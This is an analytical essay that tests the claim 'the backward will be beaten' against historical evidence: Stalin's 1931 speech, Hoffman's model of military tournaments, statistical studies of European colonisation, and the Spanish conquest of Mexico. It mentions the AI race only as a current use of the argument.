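# Does falling behind in technology lead to conquest or collapse? The historical evidence and its use in the AI race

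## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence?

Statesmen, historians and technologists have long argued that a society that falls behind its rivals in technology will lose its independence to a more advanced one or fall apart on its own. Soviet leaders used this claim to justify crash industrialisation, it is central to how China remembers its modern history, and people now use it to argue for racing to build advanced artificial intelligence.

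The best-known statement of the claim is from Stalin (1931), *The Tasks of Business Executives*. In this February speech, Stalin told Soviet industrial managers that "those who fall behind get beaten" and listed the enemies who had beaten old Russia, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced economies and had ten years to catch up. A nearly identical phrase circulates in China. Wang (2020), in *‘The Backward Will Be Beaten’*, describes it as the main lesson of the "Century of Humiliation" in Chinese public memory, referring to the period of foreign defeats that began in the 1840s, but also finds Chinese intellectuals and internet users who dispute it.

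### Four versions

People who make this argument often treat several claims as one. The most extreme is that falling behind in technology leads to conquest. A milder claim is that it leads to domination, where the weaker state survives but outsiders set the terms. Stalin's examples mostly show domination or something less severe. After its defeat in the Crimean War, for example, Russia lost the right to keep a fleet in the Black Sea but remained an independent great power.

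Another argument is that stagnation leads to collapse even without a foreign enemy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes this argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he writes that "societies, like sharks, grow or die". He holds that without growth, people come to see life as zero-sum and fight one another, and the society decays. The final version is that a country that loses its technological lead becomes exposed to any of these outcomes.

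Each version also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form, "the backward will be beaten," is a prediction about every case, so a few backward societies that survived would refute it. The weak form is that backwardness raises the risk of being beaten. No single case can settle that, because it is a claim about frequencies. Speakers tend to assert the strong form, then defend the weak one when given a counterexample.

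### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological frontier | The most advanced technology in use anywhere at a given time | Steam-powered ironclad warships in the 1860s |
| Technological lag | The distance between a society's technology and the frontier, in years or in capability | In 1866 Austrian infantry still loaded their rifles at the muzzle, while their Prussian opponents had breech-loaders |
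| Stagnation | Little or no technological progress within a society, whatever its rivals do | A village that farms with its great-grandparents' tools and methods |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology into wide use, as distinct from its invention | Hybrid corn spreading from farm to farm across the American Midwest |
| Conquest | The loss of a state's independence, or of most of its territory, to outside force | Japan's annexation of Korea in 1910 |
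| Domination | Outside control short of conquest, such as imposed treaties, indemnities and lost tariff rights | The treaties that Britain forced on Qing China in the 1840s, which left the dynasty on its throne |
| Collapse | Rapid loss of a society's political order or complexity, mainly from internal causes | The lowland Maya cities that lost their royal courts in the ninth century |

Lag is easy to confuse with stagnation, but lag is relative to rivals. A society can progress fast and still fall behind if its rivals progress faster, or stagnate without falling behind if they are stagnating too.

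Economists can measure technological lag in years. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) defines a country's lag in a technology in year *t* as *t* − *τ*, where *τ* is the year in which the United States last used the same amount of it per person. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its lag was 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. The measure uses the United States to represent the technological frontier, which is usually a good approximation, although several countries were ahead of it in mobile phones by 2002.

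The measure counts how intensively people use a technology as well as whether they have it. Comin and colleagues respond to the economist David Weil, who doubted that technology could account for the income gap between rich and poor countries. If it did, he argued, India would be working with American technology from a century ago, yet Indian firms own computers and mobile phones. They reply that it also matters how many they own. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimated both how long technologies took to arrive and how intensively they were used, for 31 technologies in 139 countries. New technologies took about 50 years to reach a country before 1950 and about 15 years after 2000, but developing economies still use them at only 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. *If Technology Has Arrived* (Comin and Mestieri,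 2018) found the same split over two centuries, with poor countries catching up in how soon technologies arrived but falling further behind in how much they used them. A country can therefore get new technologies almost as soon as the leading countries and still use them far less, so anyone who calls a country "behind" should say which measure they mean.

Conquest also has to be distinguished from domination. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, treat a state as dead when it formally loses control over its foreign policy, which works well as the boundary. Under this definition, a protectorate has lost its independence even if its ruler stays in place, because he no longer controls its diplomacy. A state that pays an indemnity but still makes its own alliances remains independent.

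For collapse, the usual starting point is the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 definition, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse* reproduces: "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* objects that definitions of this kind would count the end of the colonial empires as a collapse, though most people would celebrate it. It instead defines collapse as the loss of a population's collective capacity to meet its basic needs. This definition better captures why people fear collapse, but Tainter's is easier to apply to the distant past, because the end of a court or a tax system tends to leave traces that archaeologists can date.

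### From lag to defeat

A lag does no harm by itself. For it to end in conquest or domination, several things have to happen in turn:

1. A gap in technology exists.
2. The gap gives the advanced side military or economic superiority.
3. An advanced rival has a motive to attack or coerce, and can reach its target.
4. The weaker side can neither catch up in time nor find a protector.
5. The weaker side loses.

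Falling behind in technology may not lead to conquest or collapse, because any step in between can fail. One side may invent more while both use much the same equipment. Even if their equipment differs, the gap may be in a technology that doesn't decide wars, or poor training and command may waste the advantage.

Popular versions of the claim most often leave out motive and access. Stalin included both when he said that Russia's enemies beat her because it was profitable and they could do it with impunity. Where conquerors would lose more than they gain, a state may lag far behind for a long time without being conquered. Geography can matter as much as weakness. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that the states most vulnerable to conquest are buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly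 promise to leave it alone. A buffer need not be backward to be vulnerable in this way. Belgium was among the most industrialised countries in Europe when Germany overran it in 1914.

A country that has fallen behind can escape conquest or collapse by catching up or by finding a protector. South Korea did both. Comin and colleagues estimate that its income per person in 1950 was at a level the United States had passed 183 years earlier. By 2000 the lag was 34 years. When a better-armed North Korean army invaded in the summer of 1950, an American-led coalition saved the South Korean state. A weaker country that can neither catch up nor find a protector may still avoid defeat if terrain or stubborn resistance makes the stronger side unwilling to keep fighting.

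Because every step has to happen, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a gap exists and that each of the four remaining steps has a 70% chance. The state's chance of falling is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that states face this risk repeatedly. A risk of 5% per decade compounds to about 40% over a century (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but to only about 10% if the lag closes after twenty years. A lag's duration may therefore matter as much as its size.

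### Reading the result back into the cause

Because historians know who won, they can easily make the argument circular by treating defeat as proof that the loser was technologically behind. If losing is the evidence of lagging, no society that won can ever be counted as having lagged.

For example, China's inferiority to Japan was less obvious before their war of 1894–95 than it seemed after Japan won. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman 2004) reports that until the 1880s European and Japanese contemporaries generally rated China's main arsenal and shipyard above their Japanese competitor, and that the foreign press in 1894 mostly expected China to win. After 1895, writers in both countries reinterpreted the previous three decades in light of China's defeat. The forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, because some observers may have been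 impressed by sheer numbers, as *China and the World History of Science* notes.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) tested this habit of mind. It found that people who are told how an event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely, and change their view of which facts were relevant, even when the reported outcome is false. For one event, the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, five groups of students read the same account and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four of the groups had each been told that a different outcome was the true one (GreaterWrong, *Hindsight bias*). The finding is less secure than its fame suggests, since FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate it, of which one succeeded and two failed.

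However, the reasoning is circular regardless of the psychology. The remedy is to measure the lag with evidence from before the war, such as weapons inventories, industrial output or forecasts.

### Technology and its companions

Stalin blamed Russia's defeats on military, cultural, political, industrial and agricultural backwardness. If every kind of weakness counts as backwardness, the claim means only that weak states lose wars.

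Technology's effect is hard to separate from that of other causes because technological gaps tend to occur alongside other differences. Comin and colleagues found that countries with long lags in one technology tend to have long lags in others and in income, so comparing advanced and backward countries also means comparing rich and poor ones. Organisation can also affect the outcome. China had four separate fleets in 1894, and Elman notes that one of them did nearly all the fighting. In sixteenth-century Mexico, the Spanish had steel and gunpowder, but they also had smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs. Crediting technology with such a victory requires finding cases where the technological gap was similar but the disease or political division was absent.

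### Counting the survivors

The most common fault in arguments of this kind is to study only the societies that fell. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) pointed out that looking only at cases with a given outcome provides half the information needed. It shows what those cases have in common, but not whether cases without that outcome have it too.

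Geddes tested the point on a similar claim, the sociologist Theda Skocpol's conclusion from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military pressure helps to cause revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that met Skocpol's other conditions and counted every serious defeat, meaning a lost war with invasion or loss of territory. Only one of the eight defeats, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Two revolutions, in Mexico and Nicaragua, happened without any such defeat. She did not regard this as a refutation, because she had not picked the countries at random and her measure of threat was crude.

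The same reasoning applies to conquest. Imagine a world of 100 societies, 20 of which lose their independence. A historian studies those 20 and finds that 18 were technologically behind. Ninety per cent looks damning. Here, with invented numbers, is one way the full record might look:

| | Conquered | Survived | Share conquered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Not behind | 2 | 8 | 20% |

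In this world, lag makes no difference. Most conquered societies were behind because most societies were behind. If only the survivors change, so that 12 were behind and 68 were not, the share conquered becomes 18 out of 30 (60%) among the laggards and 2 out of 70 (3%) among the rest. Lag is then a very strong predictor of conquest, even though the historian's 20 cases are the same in both worlds.

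Case studies of famous defeats are still useful. Geddes thought case studies were ideal for working out how an outcome comes about. A close study of one conquest can show whether guns or smallpox did the damage, but not what share of backward societies escaped conquest.

Filling in the whole table takes a complete list of states, and the lists have had their own selection problem. Fazal's later book starts from the fact that nearly half the states that existed in 1816 no longer do, though some of those merged with neighbours rather than falling to an invader. But the dataset scholars have commonly used included a state only if it had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher, 2013) showed that this rule left out entire regional systems of states. It counted 363 states, and *States and their international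 relations since 1816* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) raised the count to 482. The states Butcher and Griffiths list include Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863), according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*. Many of the missing states were probably both behind Europe and short-lived. If so, the older data understate how often lagging societies fell.

Whether a country counts as conquered also depends on the dates chosen. Korea counts as conquered if the period ends in 1940 but as a survivor if judged only by today's map, so researchers have to choose the period in advance for the count to be fair.

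The collapse version of the claim needs the same table with "stagnant" in place of "behind", but the bottom row, for societies that were not stagnant, is hard to fill. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, writes that all human societies stagnated until about 1800, apart from bursts of growth that lasted a few generations at most. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) says only that stagnation was frequent. If Caprettini is right, nearly every pre-modern society was stagnant, whether it collapsed or lasted for centuries, so stagnation alone cannot explain why some fell. A test would have to compare degrees of stagnation, or compare the brief periods of growth with the longer stretches between them.

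## Why would a technological lag lead to defeat?

Most theories of why a technological lag would lead to defeat start from competition. They argue that a society that does without an effective technology lives beside others that use it, and that sooner or later these neighbors conquer it or frighten it into catching up. This supports the claim that "the backward will be beaten" more strongly if conquest is the more common outcome.

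### Removal or reform

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe named one such theory "military-economic adaptationism." By then, many historians and sociologists of technology had rejected the idea that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to follow. They had studied inventions closely and found that people's choices shaped them. The bicycle, for instance, could have ended up looking quite different. Dafoe thinks both views can be right, depending on the scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarizes his argument that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while, but economic and military competition constrains what happens at large scale.

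In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe said that many groups can at first choose whether to adopt a new technology. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage, he said, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group.

The theory can explain why changes spread even when they make people worse off. MacInnes and colleagues (2024), quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Dafoe mentions farming, which probably left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. If farmers could feed more people from the same land, and so field more fighters, they would have displaced foragers whether or not they lived better.

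Whether societies that lack a technology are conquered or adopt it, every surviving society ends up with it, but conquest alone is slow. Suppose that 50 out of 100 societies lack a decisive technology, and that each decade advanced rivals conquer 5% of those that still lack it. Their number would take about 450 years to fall to five, and the flintlock musket became obsolete in about half that time. If rivals conquered 20% a decade, the fall to five would take about a century. Conquest also has this effect only if it falls mainly on societies without the technology.

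Imitation makes the number of laggards fall much faster. If 5% are still conquered each decade but 30% of the remaining laggards adopt the technology, their number falls to five in under sixty years. Of the 45 societies that leave the group, about 38 have caught up and only 7 have lost their independence. The selection argument can therefore work even if few societies are conquered, as long as the survivors learn from those defeats. But this scenario gives little support to the strong form of the claim, because most societies that fall behind are never defeated.

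### Imitation under threat

The influential international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz put imitation near the centre of his *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no higher authority protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself. Competing states copy the military innovations of the most capable one and become more alike. A state that fails to keep up puts itself in danger, though Waltz did not think it would necessarily cease to exist. He observed that states disappear far less often than firms, and conquest has become even rarer since 1945.

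The theory is hard to refute because the survival of most states has two possible explanations. The threat of conquest may have pushed lagging states to catch up in time, or the threat may always have been small and technology may have spread through trade anyway. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to test whether states adopt technology faster when the threat is greater.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tracked the use per person of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured competition by how concentrated power was among states, based on each state's share of the world's population, city-dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. Weaker states usually back down in a dispute when a few states hold most of the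 power, and more disputes escalate when power is spread more evenly.

One theory is that governments often block new technology because established firms lobby against it. A government that gives in to them leaves its country weaker in a dispute with a foreign rival. As such disputes become more likely, giving in becomes riskier, and the firms have less reason to oppose the technology because they would suffer in a defeat too.

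Milner and Solstad's results fit this explanation. When the concentration of power among countries was one standard deviation below its average, countries increased their use of new technologies by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, which is 31% faster. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. The relationship was also about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

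The main regression uses 82,567 observations, but all countries share the same concentration score in any given year, so it effectively compares only 188 years, and neighbouring years resemble one another. Milner and Solstad found the same pattern when they ran the test on yearly averages. The index also includes steel production and energy use, which partly reflect the technology a country has already adopted, but removing them did not change the result.

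The case study is Sweden, where by 1853 parliament had spent more than 25 years debating and rejecting state funding for railways. Opponents cited earlier canals that had lost money, and some feared that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out, and the state soon decided to build. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes had known for years that railways could move troops, but the war made defence urgent, and fear was enough to change the state's policy even though nobody had attacked Sweden. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue. The concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, so the war itself may have mattered more than the balance of power.

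The study supports the reform half of Dafoe's argument. It does not test whether the states that failed to adopt new technology were conquered, and Milner and Solstad say they are not trying to explain why some countries adopt it faster than others.

### Hoffman's tournament

Some states fell behind even though they had dangerous rivals. In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2011), the economic historian Philip Hoffman points out that south-east Asian states in the eighteenth century and Latin American states in the nineteenth fought one another without developing innovative militaries. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* he argues that western Europe's rulers competed in an unusual winner-take-all tournament, and he uses a simple model to show when such a tournament will occur.

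Two rulers consider fighting over a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. Each has to pay a fixed cost *b* to take part, for example to set up an army and a tax system. They then choose how much effort to make, *z*₁ and *z*₂, at a cost of *c*₁ and *c*₂ per unit. A ruler's chance of winning is his share of the total effort, so ruler 1 expects to gain:

*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*

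He adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For ruler 1, that point comes when *Pz*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁, and for ruler 2 when *Pz*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₂. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *z*₂/*z*₁ = *c*₁/*c*₂, so a ruler whose costs are twice as high makes half as much effort. Ruler 2's chance of winning is therefore *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Once he has paid for his effort, he expects to gain *P*(*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))² − *b*. If *c*₁ is lower than *c*₂, ruler 2 is the weaker of the two, and he will fight only if:

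*P*(*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))² ≥ *b*

With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 10, the weaker ruler's prospects are as follows:

| His cost per unit of effort | His chance of winning | His expected gain from fighting | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as his rival's | 50% | 15 | Fights |
| Twice his rival's | 33% | 1.1 | Fights |
| Three times his rival's | 25% | −3.75 | Stays out |

The weaker ruler gives up once his costs are about 2.2 times his rival's. The stronger ruler then collects the prize for the fixed cost alone and gains 90, compared with 15 in a war between equals. A large enough lead can win without a battle. Japan's government yielded this way in 1854, accepting American terms because it did not think it could defeat the American squadron.

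In the model, a technological lag raises *c*, since a ruler with worse guns has to spend more to get the same fighting power. But the model assumes that a ruler who stays out loses nothing. That fits Hoffman's European kings better than it fits a society facing conquest, since he notes that the rulers of major states risked little if they lost. If the prize is instead the defender's own country, worth 300 to him and only 100 to the attacker, the defender will make as much effort as the attacker and win half the time, even with costs three times as high. Resolve can offset a technological lag, so the model does not predict that the weaker side will always submit.

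### Learning by doing

In Hoffman's account, rulers and their gunmakers improved weapons mainly by using them, and they learned more when they spent more on fighting. After each war, rulers copied the winner's weapons, tactics and organisation, and began the next war with those improvements.

One simple model treats each unit of effort as a trial that turns up a random improvement, and rulers keep the best one. If the possible improvements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* trials averages *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.91 for ten trials and 0.98 for fifty, so learning slows as a technology approaches its limits. In 1400, gunpowder weapons had far more room for improvement than the mounted archer's bow did.

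If the gap between two rulers is so large that the weaker one stays out of war, he makes no effort and so has no trials to learn from. The stronger ruler may keep learning by fighting rivals of his own size elsewhere. The lag then grows, and fighting becomes even less worthwhile for the weaker ruler. In this model, a ruler stops investing just when the danger is greatest, whereas Waltz expected danger to make states imitate one another. The weaker ruler can still import weapons and hire foreign experts, as Ottoman and Chinese rulers did, but he then depends on what others have learned.

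### What guns cost

If Hoffman is right, Europeans should have become steadily better at making weapons long before the Industrial Revolution. He tests this by comparing the price of guns with the cost of the labour, metal, wood and capital used to make them. When guns become cheaper relative to these inputs, gunmakers must be getting more out of the same inputs, which economists call growth in total factor productivity. This inference requires many small, competing producers, since prices can also fall because a monopoly has broken up. Hoffman finds that most gunmaking in England, France and Germany met this condition.

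He estimated the growth in two ways, by comparing the price of a weapon with the cost of its inputs and by comparing that price with the price of an everyday product made in a similar way (spades in England and lathing nails in France).

| Weapon | Period | Growth per year, against inputs | Growth per year, against spades or nails | Weapon prices in the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 10 |
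| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 12 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 7 |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | – | 0.8% | 62 |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 25 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 37 |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | – | 0.3% | 68 |

He found growth of 3% a year between 1399 and 1431 in Frankfurt, where records survive of the price of early handguns and the cost of making them. Metalworkers were learning to use less copper, which was risky because early guns often exploded.

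These rates were high for their time. Productivity in large pre-industrial sectors usually grew by no more than 0.1% a year, and Britain's overall productivity grew by only 0.1% to 0.35% a year even during the Industrial Revolution. At 0.6% a year, French gunfounders would have become almost seven times as productive between 1463 and 1785, compared with a gain of less than 40% at 0.1% a year.

Some of the estimates are shaky. The English musket figure rests on seven prices, and neither French musket figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. French artillery prices fell partly because cast iron replaced bronze. Iron guns had to be heavier, so the fall in price per kilogram exaggerates the saving.

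Other errors are in the opposite direction, because the price of a musket does not reflect improvements in its performance. Hoffman calculates that a French infantryman could fire about 0.2 successful shots a minute around 1600 and 2 around 1750. Flintlocks account for only about 13% of this tenfold increase. The rest came from ramrods, paper cartridges and bayonets, which allowed armies to replace their pikemen with musketeers.

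To explain conquest, Hoffman also has to show that other regions improved more slowly, but he has very little price data for them. Estimates by a Chinese official in 1619 and 1630 suggest that a musket cost three to nine times as much in China as in England or France, measured in food. Hoffman considers these figures too scanty for firm conclusions, and one of them may describe a special weapon. He relies more on the direction of trade. European guns and gunmakers went to Asia, and rarely the reverse. When Chinese emperors asked Jesuit missionaries for help with cannon in the seventeenth century, Chinese craftsmen cast the guns, perhaps as well as any in Europe. The Jesuits contributed books on how to design and test them, based on what Europeans had learned from their own wars.

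### Four conditions

In a review of Hoffman's later book on the subject, Eloranta (2016) lists four conditions for Europe's path to dominance: frequent war, high and consistent military spending, the use and improvement of gunpowder weapons, and few obstacles to military innovation. The model explains the first two. Rulers fight often when the prize is large compared with the fixed cost and no ruler is much stronger than the rest, and they spend heavily when they can raise money with little political difficulty. The other two conditions determine how much rulers learn from this fighting and spending.

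According to Hoffman, each of the major Asian powers lacked at least one of these. India's rulers fought often in the eighteenth century, but they found it too difficult politically to raise taxes and centralise their finances. In Japan, the Tokugawa shoguns defeated all their rivals and so ended the tournament. Under its strong dynasties, China had no nearby rival of equal strength, and its main enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom guns were of little use.

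Eloranta finds the argument persuasive on the whole, but thinks Hoffman neglects natural resources and how states paid for their wars. The Dutch and the British could borrow cheaply from their own merchants, which gave them a great advantage by the end of the eighteenth century. In the model, cheap credit lowers *c* just as a better musket does, so a ruler whose weapons are as good as his rival's may still stay out because weaker banking or taxation makes his costs too high. Hoffman himself says that productivity in weapons manufacture cannot explain Europe's conquests without better finance, better organisation and the divisions among Europe's opponents. The political scientist Jason Sharman doubts that Europeans had a decisive military advantage in most of their early conquests.

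## Were the less advanced societies the ones Europe conquered?

European overseas expansion is a good test of whether a technological lag leads to conquest. Over nearly five centuries, a few Western European states reached most of the inhabited world. Some of the societies they met lived by foraging, while others had guns, printing and large bureaucracies.

Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (2012), used statistics to study which countries Europeans colonised and when. Their working paper covers 111 countries with about 95% of the population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of these countries. The data also include the 19 they did not colonise, which studies of famous defeats leave out.

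A country counts as colonised if Western Europeans took most of its territory between 1462 and 1945. This includes indirect rule but not spheres of influence. The date of colonisation is the first year colonial rule was effective over at least a fifth of the country's present territory.

### Measuring how advanced societies were in 1500

Ertan and colleagues used three measures of what they call early development. One is how long ago people within each country's present borders began to get most of their calories from farming. Another is an index of state history from AD 1 to 1500, which is higher if the territory had a government above the level of the tribe, if that government was local rather than foreign, and if it ruled most of the land.

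Their third measure is a technology index for 1500, taken from *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010). Comin, Easterly and Gong recorded which of 24 technologies people in each country used before European colonisation. They grouped the technologies into five sectors, scored each from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. For example, a hypothetical society might farm by hand rather than with ploughs (2 out of 3 for agriculture) and make iron but not steel (1 out of 2 for industry). It might have a standing army and cavalry but no guns or warships (2 out of 8 for military technology), carts and horses but no compass or ocean-going ships (2 out of 6 for transport), and paper and books but no printing (2 out of 4 for communications). Its index would be 0.45.

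In 1500, Western Europe averaged 0.94 on this index and China 0.88. The Indian subcontinent and the Middle East each averaged 0.70, Africa 0.32, the Americas 0.14 and Oceania 0.12. The gap between Western Europe and China was much smaller than the gap between either of them and the Americas.

The index is crude, as Comin and colleagues acknowledge. It records whether a society had a technology but not how much of it, so a kingdom with a dozen muskets scores the same as one with ten thousand. Each country's score is based on the most advanced culture within its modern borders. Military technology makes up only a fifth of the score, so the index measures general sophistication better than fighting power.

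Even so, the group averages look just as the claim predicts:

| Average | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Never colonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology index, 1500 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| State history index | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Years since the start of farming | 3,050 | 4,090 | 6,960 |

### What predicts colonisation

Most of the countries that escaped also lie outside the tropics, and several are a very long way from Europe by sea. To separate early development from location, Ertan and colleagues ran a logit regression, which has the form:

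ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is a country's chance of becoming a colony, so *p*/(1 − *p*) is its odds, and each *x* is one of its characteristics. A negative *b* means the odds fall as that characteristic increases. Besides early development, the characteristics were latitude, how well the climate suits malaria, the overland distance colonisers had to cover, whether they had to travel by land at all, and the sailing distance from a port at the north-western tip of France. The sailing distances follow the routes in use before the Suez and Panama canals.

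When they added the three measures of early development one at a time, each made colonisation less likely. The age of agriculture had the clearest effect, with each extra thousand years of farming cutting the odds by about 30%. The evidence for technology was weaker. Its coefficient was −2.2, but if technology made no difference, a result at least this strong would still turn up about 8% of the time.

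Suppose a country has a 90% chance of becoming a colony. Raising its technology index by 0.4, roughly the gap between the early colonies and the countries that escaped, would lower that chance to 79%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 91%, which includes the original 90%, so the effect could be zero. Moving the country 3,000 nautical miles further from France, or 6.5 degrees further from the equator, would lower its chance by about as much.

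The next table shows how much of the variation each group of factors accounts for. For whether a country became a colony, it uses pseudo-R², which is 0 if the model does no better than giving every country the same 83% chance and 1 if it predicts every case perfectly.

| Factors in the model | Whether colonised (pseudo-R²) | When colonised (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Early development only | 0.247 | 0.221 |
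| Geography and disease only | 0.509 | 0.342 |
| Both | 0.564 | 0.465 |

On its own, early development explains about a quarter of the variation in which societies became colonies, but adding it to geography and disease improves the fit only from 0.509 to 0.564, because location already predicts most of what early development does. The three measures of early development also overlap. When all three are in the model, only the age of agriculture remains significant, and the technology coefficient turns positive but is too imprecise to interpret.

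Technology better predicts when colonisation happened. Among the 92 colonised countries, it is the only one of the three measures that stays significant when the model includes them all. When it is the only measure in the model, a rise of 0.2 in the index is associated with a delay of about 46 years for a country that Europeans would otherwise have colonised in 1750. However, early development explains only 6.8% of the variation in timing within Asia and Africa. Much of the worldwide result therefore seems to come from the contrast between the Americas, which Europeans colonised early, and everywhere else.

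The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), again found that societies with older agriculture, older states and more technology were less likely to be colonized and tended to be colonized later. This result held with other measures of early development and disease, and with instruments used to isolate the part of early development that came from outside causes. The effects of distance, disease and latitude depended more on which countries were in the sample. The published paper therefore supports the importance of early development more firmly than the 2012 figures do, but early development includes much besides technology.

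How long a society had farmed, for instance, could matter for reasons unrelated to weapons. Old farming societies tended to be densely populated, which left settlers little open land, and many had lived with livestock and crowd diseases for millennia. They also had more practice at government, and a state that can tax, feed an army and replace its losses is hard to conquer even if its guns are mediocre. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (2012) argues that early state development affected whether and how Europeans colonised a country.

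### Who counts as a survivor

The list of countries that escaped conquest overstates how many stayed independent, because Ertan and colleagues count only conquests by Western Europe. Seven of the 19 are former Soviet republics in Central Asia and the Caucasus, which the Russian Empire conquered. Japan annexed two more, Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910. Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign policy from 1879 to 1919, which would make Afghanistan a dead state under the definition used by Valeriano and Van Benthuysen. At least ten of the 19 therefore lost their independence.

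The Ottoman Empire also distorts the results. It ruled what are now Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan until the First World War, so Western European powers did not take these very old farming societies until then. When Ertan and colleagues left out these five countries, the pseudo-R² for early development alone rose from 0.247 to 0.451. When they left out the former Soviet republics instead, the fit of the full model fell from 0.564 to 0.498. Their main results changed little in either case, but how much early development explains depends on how one treats other empires.

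The test also does not measure domination. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) note that the published version, too, codes China and Thailand as not colonised. China therefore counts as a country that early development protected, even though Britain and others imposed treaties on it for a century.

The index records technology in 1500, but Europeans colonised most of Africa more than 350 years later. A country with a high score in 1500 may no longer have been close to the frontier when Europeans arrived in force. The Indian subcontinent and the Middle East had the same average score, yet Britain conquered India while Turkey and Iran stayed independent. The index also uses modern countries as its units, and colonisers drew many of their borders. The European scramble for Africa in the late nineteenth century therefore appears as dozens of separate cases, although a few governments made the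 decisions within a few decades.

None of these measures captures how much Europeans wanted a territory. *Land productivity and colonization* (2022) uses data on 136 present-day countries and finds that Europeans were more likely to colonise naturally productive land and kept it for longer. Colonists needed food immediately, and productive land could later supply exports to Europe. Several factors from earlier studies became statistically insignificant once the model included land productivity. Some of the apparent effect of being less advanced may therefore reflect how much Europeans wanted the land.

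### Mexico and Peru

Technology is a poor predictor of the order of conquest within the Americas. Ertan and colleagues date colonisation to 1521 in Mexico, 1533 in Peru, 1650 in the United States and 1700 in Canada. The Aztec and Inca empires were among the most advanced societies in the hemisphere, yet they fell more than a century before the foragers and small farming societies of the north. The two empires had gold, silver and millions of taxpayers, which made them worth conquering, and each had a ruler whom invaders could capture.

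Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, sixteen horses and a few cannon. The Aztecs fought with bows, slings and wooden swords edged with obsidian, a volcanic glass that cuts flesh well but shatters against steel. On open ground, armoured horsemen could break up much larger forces. But these advantages were not enough to hold the capital, Tenochtitlan, whose people drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of them.

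Cortés survived because Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state long at war with the Aztecs, took him in. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed much of the population, including the new emperor. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards, thirteen small ships with cannon to control the surrounding lake, and tens of thousands of native allies. The city fell after almost three months.

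Customs of war may have added to the Aztecs' difficulties. Parker writes in *The Cambridge Illustrated History of Warfare* that societies with plenty of land but few people often fight in ritualised ways, as in the Aztecs' "flower wars", which aimed to seize people rather than territory. An army that tries to take prisoners gives up some chances to kill. But by 1521 the Aztecs were fighting for survival, and they adapted. For example, they fixed captured Spanish swords to long poles to use against horses.

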